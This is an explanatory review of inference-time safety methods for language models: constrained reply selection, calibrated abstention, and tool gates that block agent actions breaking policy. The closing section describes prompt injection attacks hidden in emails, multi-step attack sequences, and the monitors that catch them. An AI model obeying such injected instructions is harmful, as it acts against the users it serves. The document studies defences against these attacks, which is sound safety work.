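On 1,024 test prompts, Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-20 with LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, a simpler method of safety fine-tuning, and about as harmless. Methods that steered each token with the same combined score did worse, and their replies were less helpful than the starting model's.

These results depend on which model judges the replies. The scores came from public reward and cost models. When GPT-4o mini judged the replies instead, Safe RLHF still did best and LARA was comparable to SafeDPO, but LARA's results hardly changed whether λ was 0, 0.6 (the calibrated value) or 2.0.

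The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o mini's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the public models. They may be right, but the cost model may partly be measuring something other than harm, because the multiplier is meant to make replies safer and it barely changed the ratings from one of the two judges.

LARA also moves computation from training to use, since fine-tuning happens once but best-of-20 generates and scores 20 replies for every answer. LARA suits a developer with few requests or frequently changing rules better than one with millions of requests a day.

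The limit applies only to the average cost, so LARA allows the same safety compensation as Safe RLHF. It also always releases one of the 20 replies to a prompt, even if all of them are harmful.

### A cap with a safe default

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, add a safe default, such as a refusal, to the list of candidates. They measure each reply's extra helpfulness M and extra risk Δ relative to this default. For each prompt, a small optimisation problem then chooses the probability π of releasing each candidate:

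maximise Σ πM subject to Σ πΔ ≤ T.

The cap T applies separately to each prompt, so a safe answer to one customer can't offset a risky answer to another. If no candidate improves on the default within the cap, the system releases the default. The method needs only a list of replies and their scores, so a company that rents its model can use it.

If reply C from the LARA example is the default, A has M = 3 and Δ = 3, and B has M = 2 and Δ = 1. With a cap of 1, the best policy is to always release B. With a cap of 2, it is to release A half the time and B half the time, which gives an average helpfulness of 2.5 and an average risk of 2. Half of the customers then receive a reply with a risk of 3. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh call this a hard cap, but it limits the expected risk of the random choice, not the risk of the released reply.

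For systems that must always give the same answer, they suggest releasing the most probable candidate. This can break even the average cap. For example, with T = 2.5, the solution gives A a probability of 0.75, so the system would always release A, with a risk of 3. A developer who needs a limit on every reply should first remove all candidates above it.

In one comparison, Safety Game and an ordinary filter used the same risk scores from Llama Guard, a public safety classifier. The test had 440 unsafe instructions, each with 16 candidate replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The filter discarded replies that scored above a threshold and released the most helpful one left. At its best threshold, it chose a safe reply for 338 instructions, while Safety Game chose one for 419. The additional safe replies had scores in the uncertain range from 0.1 to 0.5.

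Results were less consistent when each model judged its own candidates. With LLaMA-2-7B, 5% of choices were unsafe, compared with 27% for the best alternative. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, 42% were unsafe, compared with 22% for the best alternative. The selection rule was the same, so the difference comes from the scores. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh call the scorer's accuracy the bottleneck.

They also prove that if every risk score is within ε of the true risk, lowering the cap by 2ε keeps the true expected risk below the original cap. The factor is 2 because the candidate's score and the default's score can both be wrong. With T = 2 and ε = 0.3, the system would enforce a cap of 1.4. But the theorem requires a known limit on the largest error. A learned scorer usually comes with an average accuracy, which doesn't rule out a dangerous reply with a score near zero.

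### "Almost sure" safety with a fallible cost model

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that aims to keep every reply within a safety budget. It subtracts a harm score from the budget for each part of the reply as the model writes it. With a budget of 10 and scores of 4, 3 and 5, the remaining budget falls to 6, 3 and −2, so the reply fails. Scores can't be negative, so a harmless sentence can't make up for a harmful one.

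InferenceGuard generates several continuations at a time and keeps the most promising. A small network, the critic, uses the main model's internal state to predict whether an unfinished reply will stay within budget. The system heavily penalizes continuations that the critic predicts will exceed the budget.

Ji and colleagues prove that the best possible policy for this problem stays within budget with probability 1, provided that a policy with finite cost exists. In their tests, 100% of replies from Beaver-7B-v3, which had earlier safety training, stayed within budget, compared with 91.04% from Alpaca-7B, which had none. The theorem does not cover the actual search, which tries a limited number of continuations and relies on a critic that can be wrong.

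The 100% figure comes from the same cost model that defines the budget and guides the search, so a harmful reply that this model scores as harmless counts as a success. The cost model came from the Safe RLHF project, where such models classified only about 85% of test replies correctly in the later rounds.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of a model's replies are harmful, and the cost model passes 5% of the harmful replies and all of the harmless ones. Then 0.5% of all replies are harmful but pass. If the system releases the first reply that passes, about 0.55% of its answers are harmful, although the measured safety rate is 100%.

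Choosing the most helpful reply can make this worse, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question may well score higher on helpfulness than a refusal. If the errors are independent, at least one of 20 candidates is harmful but passes the filter on 9.5% of prompts. If such a reply is always chosen, 9.5% of the released answers are harmful, nearly as many as if the model had written a single reply with no filter. With four candidates, the figure is 2%.

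Generating more candidates raises the chance of finding a good reply, but also the chance of finding one that the cost model misjudges. The cost model can't detect its own errors, so to measure how often this happens, the developer needs people, or a scorer trained on different data, to check a sample of the released replies.

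## Declining to answer under uncertainty

A filter that scores replies for harm won't enforce the airline's rule against stating uncertain fares, because a wrong fare looks as harmless as a right one. To follow that rule, the assistant has to abstain when its answer is too likely to be wrong. It can say it doesn't know, or pass the question to a human agent.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that a pattern-recognition system that can decline to classify an input does best by answering only when the expected cost of answering is below the cost of declining. Suppose a wrong fare from an airline's assistant costs the airline $50 on average, and passing a question to an agent costs $5. If the assistant is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 50 × (1 − p) dollars, which is below $5 when p is above 0.9.

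If an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c, the system should answer when p, the probability that its answer is correct, exceeds 1 − c. At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system then doesn't need to distinguish a p of 0.88 from one of 0.96, because it answers in both cases. For yes-or-no questions, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that c has to be below 0.5, because a random guess carries an average penalty of only 0.5.

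Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability of being right, but a model only estimates it. If the assistant is 95% confident in its answers about international fares but right only 80% of the time, each answer costs the airline $10 on average, twice as much as passing the question on. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. The airline could set a stricter threshold for international fares.

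Errors in a model's confidence can be large. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-14B judge whether its own answers to trivia questions were true, and used the probability of the word "True" as its confidence. The system answered only when its confidence met a threshold, and the researchers averaged the results for thresholds of 65% and 85%. With the raw probabilities, it answered 71% of questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. After the researchers corrected the probabilities using 500 other questions, it answered 20% of questions and got 23% of those answers wrong.

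### The risk curve

Loosening the threshold raises the answer rate and usually also the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers given. Plotting selective risk against answer rate for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose the assistant ranks its answers to ten fare questions from most to least certain, and the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong. If it gives only the first four answers, its selective risk is 0%. Giving five raises the risk to 20%, giving seven lowers it to 14%, and giving all ten raises it to 30%. The curve rises overall but dips after the fifth answer because the sixth and seventh are correct.

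Semantic entropy is a common score for ranking answers by uncertainty. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and computes −Σ q ln q, where q is each group's share of the samples. The entropy is zero if all ten samples agree, and 0.61 if seven give a fare of $280 and three give $300.

### Choosing a threshold from held-out questions

A score of 0.61 doesn't tell the developer how often such answers are wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure from July 2026 that turns any such score into a threshold:

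1. Run the model on held-out questions with known answers. Record the uncertainty score of each answer and whether it is correct.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers it would accept and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate of the accepted answers.
4. Keep the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. If none passes, report that the target is unattainable.

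Suppose a threshold accepts 500 answers, 15 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but it could be this low by chance even if the true rate is above 5%. The exact Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the error rate at which 15 or fewer errors in 500 answers would occur only 5% of the time. That rate is about 4.6%, so the threshold meets a 5% target.

Hoeffding's bound has a simpler formula, the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)), where γ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong and n is the number of accepted answers. With γ = 0.05 and n = 500, it adds 5.5 points to the observed 3%, and the total of about 8.5% misses the target. The added amount doesn't depend on the number of errors, so the threshold would fail even if all 500 answers were correct.

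Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If 20 thresholds have error rates slightly above the target and are tested independently, the probability that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. Testing thresholds on the same questions makes the tests dependent, which usually lowers this probability, but the developer can't assume that. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, so each of 20 bounds may be too low only 0.25% of the time.

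| Answers accepted | Errors | Observed rate | Exact bound, one threshold | Exact bound, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| 400 | 7 | 1.75% | 3.3% | 4.5% |

With the correction, the threshold that accepts 500 answers fails and the developer has to use the one that accepts 400.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5% among thresholds. The developer orders the thresholds from strict to loose in advance, tests each at the full 95% confidence level and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The first threshold can't be too strict, because even with no errors, the exact bound on the error rate falls below 5% only with at least 59 accepted answers.

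Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for the version that divides the 5%. In their experiments they use the undivided 5% and cite fixed-sequence testing as the reason. That method stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. The proof therefore doesn't cover the experiments, although the measured error rates were mostly within the targets.

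Each dataset was split in half 100 times, with one half used for calibration and the other for testing. CommonsenseQA is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA has open-ended questions. The results are for a 5% target.

| Data and model | Error rate with no abstention | Exact bound: errors, answer rate | Hoeffding: errors, answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4%, 66% | 2.3%, 45% |
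| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1%, 39% | No threshold passed |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5%, 4% | No threshold passed |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0%, 62% | No threshold passed |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2%, 72% | 2.5%, 53% |

The first row shows the method's best result. Declining a third of the questions cut Qwen2.5-14B's error rate by almost three quarters. The 4.4% is an average over splits with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so perhaps one split in six exceeded 5%, though some of that spread is noise from the test questions.

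Vicuna-13B's 5.5% is above the target. A threshold passed in only 14 of its 100 splits, and the procedure reported failure in the other 86. The theorem limits how often the procedure returns an unsafe threshold out of all attempts, including those where it returns nothing. Five unsafe thresholds in 100 attempts would be within that limit, but they would make up more than a third of the 14 that a developer could deploy. A developer who keeps collecting new calibration data until a threshold passes should therefore trust the result less.

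### Guarantees that sound alike

Conformal prediction sets that contain the true answer 90% of the time can still be wrong more than 10% of the time when they contain only one answer. Suppose an assistant quotes a fare only when its set contains exactly one, which happens for half of the questions. If all the sets that miss the true fare are in that half, 20% of the fares it quotes are wrong.

Prediction sets also work poorly for open-ended text. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that a correct answer can have many equivalent wordings, so there is no practical way to score "the true answer". Some methods sample candidate answers instead, which works only if a correct one is among the samples. The paper also distinguishes the probability that the system answers and is wrong from the probability that it is wrong given that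 it answers. Some earlier work limits the first. If that limit is 5% and the system answers 20% of questions, a quarter of its answers may be wrong, so users need a limit on the second.

Even that limit has a weaker and a stronger version. A guarantee on the expected error rate limits only the average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. If half of those sets lead to a threshold with 2% errors and half to one with 8%, and both thresholds answer equally often, the average is 5%. But the airline calibrates only once, so it could end up with the 8% threshold. A high-probability guarantee, like the one Dong and Shinnou prove, limits the share of calibration sets that lead to an error rate above the target.

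Guarantees on the expected error rate usually allow more answers. One approach gives each accepted error a loss of 1 − α and each accepted correct answer a loss of −α, where α is the target error rate. At α = 0.05, one error offsets 19 correct answers. If the losses add up to zero or less, the observed error rate is within the target. For example, 485 correct answers and 15 errors give a total of −10.

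Lin and Dong (2026) explain in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that this total can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, depending on whether the next answer is wrong. This is a problem because the standard theorem for controlling an expected loss covers only losses that move in one direction. Lin and Dong therefore accept a threshold only if it and every stricter one pass with a small safety margin, and they claim control of the error rate only as the calibration set grows without limit. With a target error rate of 15%, their method had error rates of 14.3% on a conversational test and 13.8% on medical questions. It answered 46% and 59% of the questions, respectively, six to seven percentage points more than with Hoeffding's bound.

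### Starting from a threshold already known to be safe

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an example in which the guarantee fails. With 25 calibration questions and a 20% target, they calculate exactly the expected error rate from choosing the loosest threshold that passes. It is 20.8%, slightly above the target.

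Their own method, from November 2026, uses separate data for each of three steps:

1. Propose candidate thresholds.
2. Certify a strict one, the anchor, and measure its margin, which is the answer rate times the gap between the target and the error rate.
3. Loosen the threshold past the anchor, but only as far as the margin could pay for if every additional answer were wrong.

Suppose the anchor answers 60% of questions and gets 5% of those answers wrong, while the target error rate is 20%. Its margin is 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.09. With about 1,000 calibration questions, each additional answer reduces the margin by at most 0.8/1,000, so the threshold can move past about 112 more answers.

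The researchers tested four Qwen models on three datasets, with 100 random splits each. The table shows answer rates and error rates for some of them at a 20% target. "Plain search" takes the loosest passing threshold. The last column gives results for the better of the new method's two versions.

| Data and model | Plain search | Anchor alone | Stability-compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.96%, 16.0% | 67.3%, 5.4% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
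| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8%, 10.4% | 80.6%, 4.1% | 92.8%, 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% | 37.2%, 9.9% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

The method is safe but often much stricter than the target requires. In the first row, the model could have answered almost every question and still met the target, but the method declined more than a fifth of them. Most of these unnecessary refusals came from how the researchers chose the anchor. When they used the loosest certified anchor instead of the one with the largest margin, the answer rate rose to 99.97%, with 16.0% errors. In the last row, the anchor's margin was too small to allow any expansion.

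Wang and colleagues also compared their method with Learn then Test, an established method that gives a high-probability guarantee for the specific threshold the developer uses. Learn then Test answered more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons. A developer who will calibrate once and then deploy the result therefore has little reason to choose the newer method.

The first row also shows that selective risk is an average. Moving past the anchor added about 10 answers per 100 questions, and 23% of these were wrong. The overall error rate stayed within the 20% target only because the earlier answers were more accurate. Chow's rule avoids this because it is applied to each answer separately, but it needs accurate probabilities.

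### Answers that are confident and wrong

A threshold can only separate answers that have different scores. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that the small model Qwen3-4B gave many TriviaQA answers with semantic entropy near zero, some correct and some wrong. If the airline's assistant repeats the same outdated fare in all ten samples, the answer's entropy is zero. If 10% of zero-entropy answers are wrong, no entropy threshold can bring the error rate below 10% without declining every question.

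On a set of biomedical questions, using entropy scores to decide when Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model, should answer couldn't bring the error rate below 15% at any useful answer rate. When the researchers set a stricter target, the error rate on test questions stayed well above it. They had chosen the loosest threshold whose observed error rate met the target, without a confidence bound. A bound would probably have rejected those thresholds, which is safer but would leave the system answering no questions.

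Phillips and colleagues partly solved the problem with a correctness probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. The probe gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy. Neither signal was always better. For Qwen, the probability that a wrong answer gets a riskier score than a correct one was 0.89 with the probe and 0.84 with entropy. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.81 with the probe and 0.88 with entropy. Combining the two usually improved both the risk-coverage curve and how closely the error rate followed the target. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical test. The probe needs labelled answers for training, and the researchers tested only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

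### Questions unlike the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that future questions are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that both come from the same mixture. An airline that calibrates in spring and introduces a new fare class in summer breaks this assumption without changing the model.

Terven and colleagues measured the effect by applying their probability correction for TriviaQA, unchanged, to NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. With thresholds of 65% and 85%, accurate probabilities would keep the error rate below 35%. The measured rate rose from 23% on TriviaQA to 64% on NQ-Open, although the system answered only 11% of the NQ-Open questions. Automatic grading overstates these rates because it requires a match with a listed answer. When a person reviewed 62 of the answers graded as wrong, across the study's methods and both datasets,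 40 were correct. The sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to calculate a corrected error rate.

Customers can also choose their questions deliberately. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, drop the assumption about the mixture of questions and keep adjusting the threshold during use. Their method, ExAUL, keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds and repeats these steps:

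1. Draw a threshold at random, favouring those with higher weights.
2. Answer if the model's confidence is at least as high as the threshold. Otherwise abstain.
3. Collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answer.
4. Lower the weights of thresholds that would have led to errors or unnecessary abstention.

ExAUL can use one piece of feedback to update many thresholds. If the model's confidence was 0.7 and the customer rejected the answer, the system would have released the same wrong answer at any threshold up to 0.7. If the system abstained at that confidence, it would also have abstained at every threshold above 0.7. This lets ExAUL learn nearly as fast as a method that is given the right answer every time.

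The guarantee covers the whole stream of questions and is loose at first. The gap between the proved limit and the target shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions. For a system that answers 60% of questions, the limit at 95% confidence is about 12 percentage points above the target after 30,000 questions and about 1.2 points above it after 3 million.

Measured results were much better than that. In one test with GPT-5.4, a second model saw the system's past decisions and chose questions to make it fail. The adversary first asked only hard questions, which made the system abstain more, and then mixed in easy ones to get it to answer more often again. The error rate stayed under the 20% target over 15,000 questions.

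But ExAUL exceeded its target error rate when most questions were hard. With a 10% target and a steady mixture of 80% NQ and 20% TriviaQA questions, 13.8% of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong. Across mixtures, error rates were about 16% to 21% on NQ and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, so ExAUL met the overall target only when enough questions were easy.

The guarantee also depends on the feedback to identify errors, and the feedback may be wrong. A customer quoted too low a fare has good reason to give the answer a thumbs-up. In the experiments, a language model supplied the feedback and agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

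### Grading that rewards guessing

The methods so far decide whether to release a model's answer without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training doesn't produce this behaviour. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

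Kalai and colleagues trace some errors back to the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Facts like birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer those it hasn't memorised. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts wrong answers for at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer when uncertain, but developers optimise for benchmarks that penalise this. The researchers therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, since a few extra tests for hallucination wouldn't outweigh the many that reward guessing. They published a follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

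Chow's rule provides a better score. In the version Terven and colleagues give, a correct answer earns 1 − τ points, an error loses τ and abstaining earns 0. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is p − τ, so answering is worthwhile only when p is above τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the more common form, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts λ for an error, so answering is worthwhile when p > λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. A model trained with one penalty has a fixed balance between errors and answers, so a developer who later wants a stricter model has to train another one. The paper instead trains a model to follow stated confidence targets. *Rewarding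 Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" shifts the balance between accuracy and false answers.

### Training the model compared with checking its answers

Models should abstain from some questions for reasons other than difficulty. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details and outdated information. For example, a model can't answer an airline customer who asks "How much is the fare?" without naming a route. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones.

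Later work suggests that models can often recognise unanswerable questions but don't use this ability. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain from unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. On the paper's test, this training helped more than increasing model size did.

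For questions that do have an answer, Terven and colleagues compared the two routes. They trained four variants of Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, using the score above. They also trained a separate selector, a modified copy of the model that predicts whether the original's answer is correct, and calibrated it on held-out TriviaQA questions. The table gives averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

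| Method | TriviaQA: answer rate, errors | NQ-Open: answer rate, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows abstention | 79%, 43% | 57%, 74% |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 28%, 22% | 10%, 49% |
| Model's own confidence, calibrated | 20%, 23% | 11%, 64% |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 31%, 15% | 10%, 43% |

The selector gave more answers and made fewer errors than the calibrated confidence score on TriviaQA, and it improved in all three training runs. The reinforcement-learning results varied too much between runs to show which variant was best. On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than a system that never answers.

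Reinforcement learning may still be able to teach abstention. Each run in the comparison used only 504 questions, and larger experiments might overcome a weakness in the score. Training compares several replies to the same question, so if all of them attempt an answer, the threshold lowers every score by the same amount and the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had clearer success with a simpler task, in which the model decides before attempting a problem whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. The researchers first ran each model five times per problem to see what it could solve, then rewarded decisions that matched the results. Qwen3-4B made the right decision on 88% of mathematics problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 79% after supervised training on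 a stronger model's explanations.

Training on the bare labels left six models with an average of 34% of their original mathematics performance, while reinforcement learning preserved all of it. A developer who trains a model to recognise its limits should therefore also test whether the training has changed what the model can do.

Training a model to abstain can improve its decisions on many kinds of question, including those with false premises, and requires no second component at inference. It can't guarantee a particular error rate, because the reward sets how likely an answer must be to be correct before answering is better than abstaining, but doesn't ensure that the model estimates that likelihood correctly. A calibrated threshold on a confidence score can guarantee an error rate, but only for questions like those in the calibration set, and it doesn't help if the score fails to distinguish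 right answers from wrong ones.

A developer can combine training with calibration by training the model first, fixing its weights and then calibrating. Any later change to the weights can change both the answers and their scores, so it requires a new calibration. Stricter error targets require more labelled answers. With 95% confidence and a single threshold, certifying an error rate below 1% requires at least 299 accepted answers with no errors, and certifying a rate below 0.1% requires at least 2,995.

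## Limiting what a model can do through its interface

An airline's assistant can pay a refund only by writing a tool call, a structured request such as `refund(booking="K7Q2", amount=340)`, which other software carries out. A tool gate, which is code between the model and that software, allows or blocks each proposed action. Constrained decoding can ensure that the request is valid JSON, and the gate can compare the amount with the fare on record.

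A gate checks fixed conditions, whereas a learned filter estimates how risky a request looks. The gate therefore always makes the same decision about the same request in the same circumstances. A customer might talk the model into overpaying, but that doesn't change the conditions the gate checks.

### Five kinds of restriction

The table lists restrictions from strongest to weakest. The strongest is to leave out the tool for an action, because the model then can't take that action. The gate needs more information to apply the weaker restrictions.

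| Restriction | Airline example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool out | The assistant drafts refund requests for staff to pay | Staff approve a bad draft |
| Typed arguments and fixed choices | The tool takes a booking and "full" or "half", and computes the amount itself | A refund on the wrong booking |
| Permissions for each task | The tool works only on the booking that the customer asked about | A refund that the airline has already paid |
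| Conditions on the current state | The amount can't exceed the fare minus earlier refunds | A refund that the customer hasn't agreed to |
| Conditions on earlier actions | The customer must first confirm this refund | An unwise refund that meets every condition |

Real systems combine several of these. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses permissions based on the user's request, bans that apply to every task, and steps the agent must complete when a situation is unclear, such as getting the user's approval.

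A company that uses other developers' tools may not know which ones to leave out. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested 16 tools, eight of which hid harmful behaviour behind an innocent description. Using descriptions alone, their rules rejected five of the harmful tools and five of the harmless ones. When they added records of each tool's effects in a mock environment and its system calls (requests to the operating system), the rules rejected six harmful tools and no harmless ones.

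### The refund rule as a predicate

The airline's cap and its confirmation rule fit in one short predicate, a condition that is either true or false:

```
allow refund(booking, amount) if
    0 < amount ≤ fare(booking) − refunded(booking)
    and confirmed(booking, amount)
```

Suppose booking K7Q2 cost $300, the airline has refunded nothing, and the customer has agreed to a $280 refund. A call for $280 meets both conditions, so the gate passes it to the payment system. A call for $340 fails the first condition even if the customer has agreed to that amount, so the gate returns an error identifying the violated rule.

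The gate must not rely on the model for its facts. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the model can't make `confirmed` true by writing "the customer has approved this". Its gate also lets the agent use each confirmation for only one attempt. In one test, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent silently tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the customer had confirmed only once, and the agent handed the case to a human.

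### Compiling a written policy into rules

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language. NOMOS translates a policy into rules once, before the agent starts work:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times.
3. A program compares the candidates with the tool definitions, repairs or rejects those that can't work, and keeps the ones that most of the five runs produced.
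4. The gate loads the remaining rules, each stored with the clause it came from.

People still have to write the list of conditions and the code that evaluates them.

The third step matters because many candidate rules don't work. One policy for an online shop required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have progressed. For the airline policy in *τ²-Bench*, the checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates, and 10 rules remained after the program merged duplicates. In a separate test without any checks, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could never work.

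Yu and colleagues tested the 10 rules on 50 airline tasks, with five attempts at each. They also tested a second language model that read the whole conversation before every booking change and decided whether to allow the change.

| | No gate | Compiled rules | Language-model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 20% | 32% | 38% |
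| Average time per conversation | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Verifier calls in 250 conversations | 0 | 0 | 347 |

The differences in success between the rules and the verifier could be due to chance. But the gate needs only about 3 microseconds per decision, while the verifier needs a model call. A company that can't send customer data to an outside provider would also have to run its own verifier. With a smaller local model as the verifier, only 16% of tasks succeeded in all five attempts.

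The improvement of 8.4 percentage points per attempt over no gate could also be due to chance, but the gains in solving the same task two, three or four times in a row were statistically significant.

The gate had a much larger effect on violations. Judged by a separate set of 16 hand-written rules, 66.3% of the agent's booking changes broke the policy without the gate, compared with 2.6% with it. The 66.3% figure assumes that every change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the figure falls to 36.8%. The agent also made only about a third as many changes with the gate, 116 instead of 353.

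In *τ²-Bench*'s retail tasks, the share of changes that were violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, while the number of changes stayed almost the same. Just over half of the remaining violations involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

### When refusing an action helps to complete the task

A gate can increase the number of completed tasks, even though it can only stop actions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) explain why in *Reason Less, Verify More*. Some tools carry out any well-formed request. The cancellation tool in *τ²-Bench*, for example, will cancel a booking even when the policy forbids it, and report no error. When GPT-4o mini ran the airline tasks, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any error message, so the agent had no reason to correct itself.

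Reddy and colleagues added four gates, each a small function that reads the proposed call and the database. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with three times as many runs. The share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The five-point rise on the other 24 tasks could be due to chance.

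Each refusal came with a reason, which the agent could use to make a new plan. The researchers didn't test refusals without reasons, so the reasons may account for part of the gain. Some agents still fail to recover. On one task, the gates repeatedly blocked the same kind of call, and the agent failed all five attempts.

Gates add little when the tools already check the rules. On eight retail tasks whose tools return an error for many forbidden actions, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug in one gate, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

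Yu and colleagues found no gain in retail success either, although their gate prevented many violations there. The gate mostly refused changes that lacked confirmation. Such changes can still leave the database in the state the benchmark expects, so success rates can fail to reflect much of what a gate does.

The four gates also raised the success rate of GPT-5.2, a stronger model, from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers haven't repeated that test, and neither model is current. Gates have less room to improve a model's results when it attempts fewer forbidden actions.

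### Rules about earlier actions

Some actions are harmful only because of what came before them. Ravindran and Deochake give the example of an agent that reads customer records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. Each tool is acceptable alone, but together they can send private records to an outside service. In a test with 20 scenarios, the system made every decision correctly with its full set of rules. A version without the rules about combinations allowed four of the harmful workflows, and its accuracy fell to 80%. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the system would handle unfamiliar workflows.

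Not every rule language can express conditions on the order of actions. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use Cedar, a language for access rules, and note that it limits such conditions because it evaluates each request separately.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) use temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "only if an approval came earlier". They wrote five general rules that require approval before risky actions such as deleting data or sending money, and applied them to recorded runs from two benchmarks. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains 483 attacks that reach a harmful action through a series of ordinary-looking steps.

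The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks against GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs, and a gate with that many false alarms would be unusable. These false alarms are largely due to the benchmark. Each AgentDojo run contains a single user message and no approvals, so a rule that requires approval flags every risky action, as a ban would.

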